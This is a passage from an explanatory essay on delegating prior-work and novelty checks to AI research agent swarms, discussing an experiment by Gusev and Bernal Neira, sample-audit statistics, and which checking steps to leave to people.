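The Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which set publishing standards, do not accept AI tools as authors and expect people to disclose that they used them (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). ICLR's 2026 policy also requires disclosure and holds the human authors responsible for everything in the paper. Authors therefore can't answer a complaint about missing credit by saying that the agent found no earlier work.

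Most builders of research agents take the same view. Abdelmoneum and colleagues built a system that tries to refute its own novelty claims, but they leave judgments of novelty, correctness and faithful citation to people. They call novelty an "open-world" judgment because no fixed collection contains everything that might matter. This is a good reason to word claims modestly, but a weaker reason to have people do the searching, since they can't search everything either.

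### The case for delegation

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University argue that agents can take over the check for known results. They base this on an experiment with swarms, or large groups, of agents. They gave the agents a description of a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and instructions to make original and correct contributions without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results.

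Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the ordinary Claude Code and Codex programs, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs involved thousands of agents, all on one computer. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices.

By 25 September 2026 they had produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They had also proposed eight programs of laboratory experiments in catalysis. One draft claims to disprove a published conjecture about relaxations, which are simplified versions of hard optimization problems. Most of the others claim smaller advances, such as sharper bounds.

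Gusev and Bernal Neira could not keep up with their agents' output. Checking all 53 items at three working days each would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. They consider three days short for a careful check, and the agents are still running. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have read, and a computer has checked some of the proofs. They released everything unedited, say that some of it may be wrong or already known, and plan to submit whatever survives their own review.

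The agents also corrected some serious mistakes before any person reviewed the work. In one project they reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by other agents found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the old records passed the repaired check, and a new round of calculations raised the total to 203.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that agents read more papers than the researchers could, read them faster and covered more fields. Comparing a result with earlier work is a task of searching and reading, so they see no reason to reserve it for people. They add that human reviewers are not a high standard, citing a trial in which 221 reviewers found on average only two of the eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript. A reviewer's reputation is rarely tested, whereas experts can measure an agent's error rate by checking a random sample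 of its verdicts, and can repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

They caution that neither they nor their agents could reach all of the literature, partly because of paywalls, so a result called new is one that the search did not find in the sources available at the time. Their prompts sensibly require an agent that identifies a relevant paper but can't get the full text to record the paper as unread and put it on a list for the researchers.

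### How good is the evidence?

The experiment is good evidence that agents can produce and search far more than two people can review. It provides much less evidence about how reliably the agents recognize old results. Through their searches, the agents identified some of their own results as already known, and Gusev and Bernal Neira set those aside, but nobody knows how many others went undetected.

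Gusev and Bernal Neira ask sceptics why, if the results are trivial, the agents did not find them in the literature. The searches may have missed them. The two researchers themselves cite a test in which agents had to find particular papers among three million and found less than a tenth of the hard ones. The models tested were older than those in the swarms, so the figure may no longer apply, but there is no newer figure for the swarms.

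Other large projects also suggest that finding out what is already known takes much of the effort. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project in which AI proposed solutions to 212 open Erdős problems. People graded 200 of the solutions and found 63 correct, but only 13 were meaningful, and most of the 13 were rediscoveries.

Using more agents as checkers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. They therefore recommend combining models from different companies with formal checks and human review.

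### What a sample audit can establish

An audit by sampling works as follows. Agents label a large number of claims as new, and experts investigate a random selection. Suppose that a share p of the labels is wrong. The chance that a sample of n claims contains no wrong label is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

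| Claims checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even if thirty checks find no errors, nearly one novelty claim in ten could still be false. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding which drafts to read first, but it is too high for relying on a particular headline claim. An audit measures how reliable the labels are on average, so a very important claim needs its own check.

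The sample also has to be random. Gusev and Bernal Neira report no major errors in what they have read, but they don't say how many claims that covers or how they chose them, so their reading doesn't establish an error rate, and they don't claim one.

Claims from the same paper are not independent, because one bad search can affect all of them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit of 1,814 references in 49 papers by Google's ScientistTwo, which found no invented references. If every reference were independent, the true rate of invented references would be below 0.2%. But if invented references tend to cluster in a few papers, the number of papers matters more, and with none found in 49 papers, up to 5.9% of papers could still contain some.

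The biggest difficulty with auditing novelty is that the auditor can miss earlier work too. Someone who checks a calculation can usually tell whether it is right. Someone who checks a novelty claim has to search, and may fail to find the same obscure paper that the agent missed. If the auditor recognizes only a share h of the false claims, a clean sample allows an error rate of

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / h

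If an auditor checks 30 novelty claims and finds none false, the 95% upper limit on the share of false claims is 9.5%, assuming the auditor catches every false claim. If the auditor catches only half of them, the limit rises to 19%. Checking more claims won't reveal prior work behind a paywall that neither the agent nor the auditor can get past.

One remedy is for auditors to plant results whose source they already know, reworded so that the agent can't match them by name, and count how many it labels as new. This directly measures how often the agent misses prior work, and tests of automated novelty checks do the same with disguised papers. Some of the planted results should come from obscure sources and other fields, since an agent that recognizes disguised conference papers may still miss a thesis.

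Sampling saves the most work when the collection is large. If a random sample of 30 papers from a collection of only 45 contained no bad ones, that would be stronger evidence than the table suggests. At the same confidence, at most two of the 45 would be bad. But checking 30 papers at three days each would take 90 working days. Checking novelty alone should be quicker, because the three days also cover correctness and usefulness.

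### Which steps to hand over

Agents are probably better than most people at listing alternative names for a method, running hundreds of searches, following citations in both directions and comparing versions of a paper. They can also read appendices and code that a busy researcher would skip. In the pruning case, an agent told to look for any method that rescales rows or columns after weights are removed would have had a good chance of finding the preprint by Yu and colleagues. A check done by people alone would be slower and probably less complete.

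Agents can also draft the equations and the table of closest work, but a person should read those entries. Reading them takes far less time than the search, and errors in them do the most damage. In the TabPFN experiment, the agent found the relevant earlier method but still listed the same idea as its own contribution.

Other steps depend on access that agents usually lack. A specialist may remember a talk without slides, a student's unfinished thesis, or an idea that several groups tried and dropped because it didn't work. Reviewers know of confidential submissions but aren't allowed to reveal them. An agent could write the email to a specialist, but the reply may depend on whether the specialist knows and trusts the person asking. Specialists also forget things, so their failure to recognize an idea is only weak evidence that it is new.

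The last step, wording the claim, requires little technical skill once the table exists, and an agent could write "closely related to Yu and colleagues" as easily as a person could. But a stronger claim benefits the authors, and if it is false, other researchers lose credit, so someone has to take responsibility for the wording.

Gusev and Bernal Neira agree that responsibility must rest with a person or an institution, but they warn that a responsible person who cannot check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". An author who delegates the search should therefore at least read the closest earlier paper for each main claim and know which relevant papers nobody could open.
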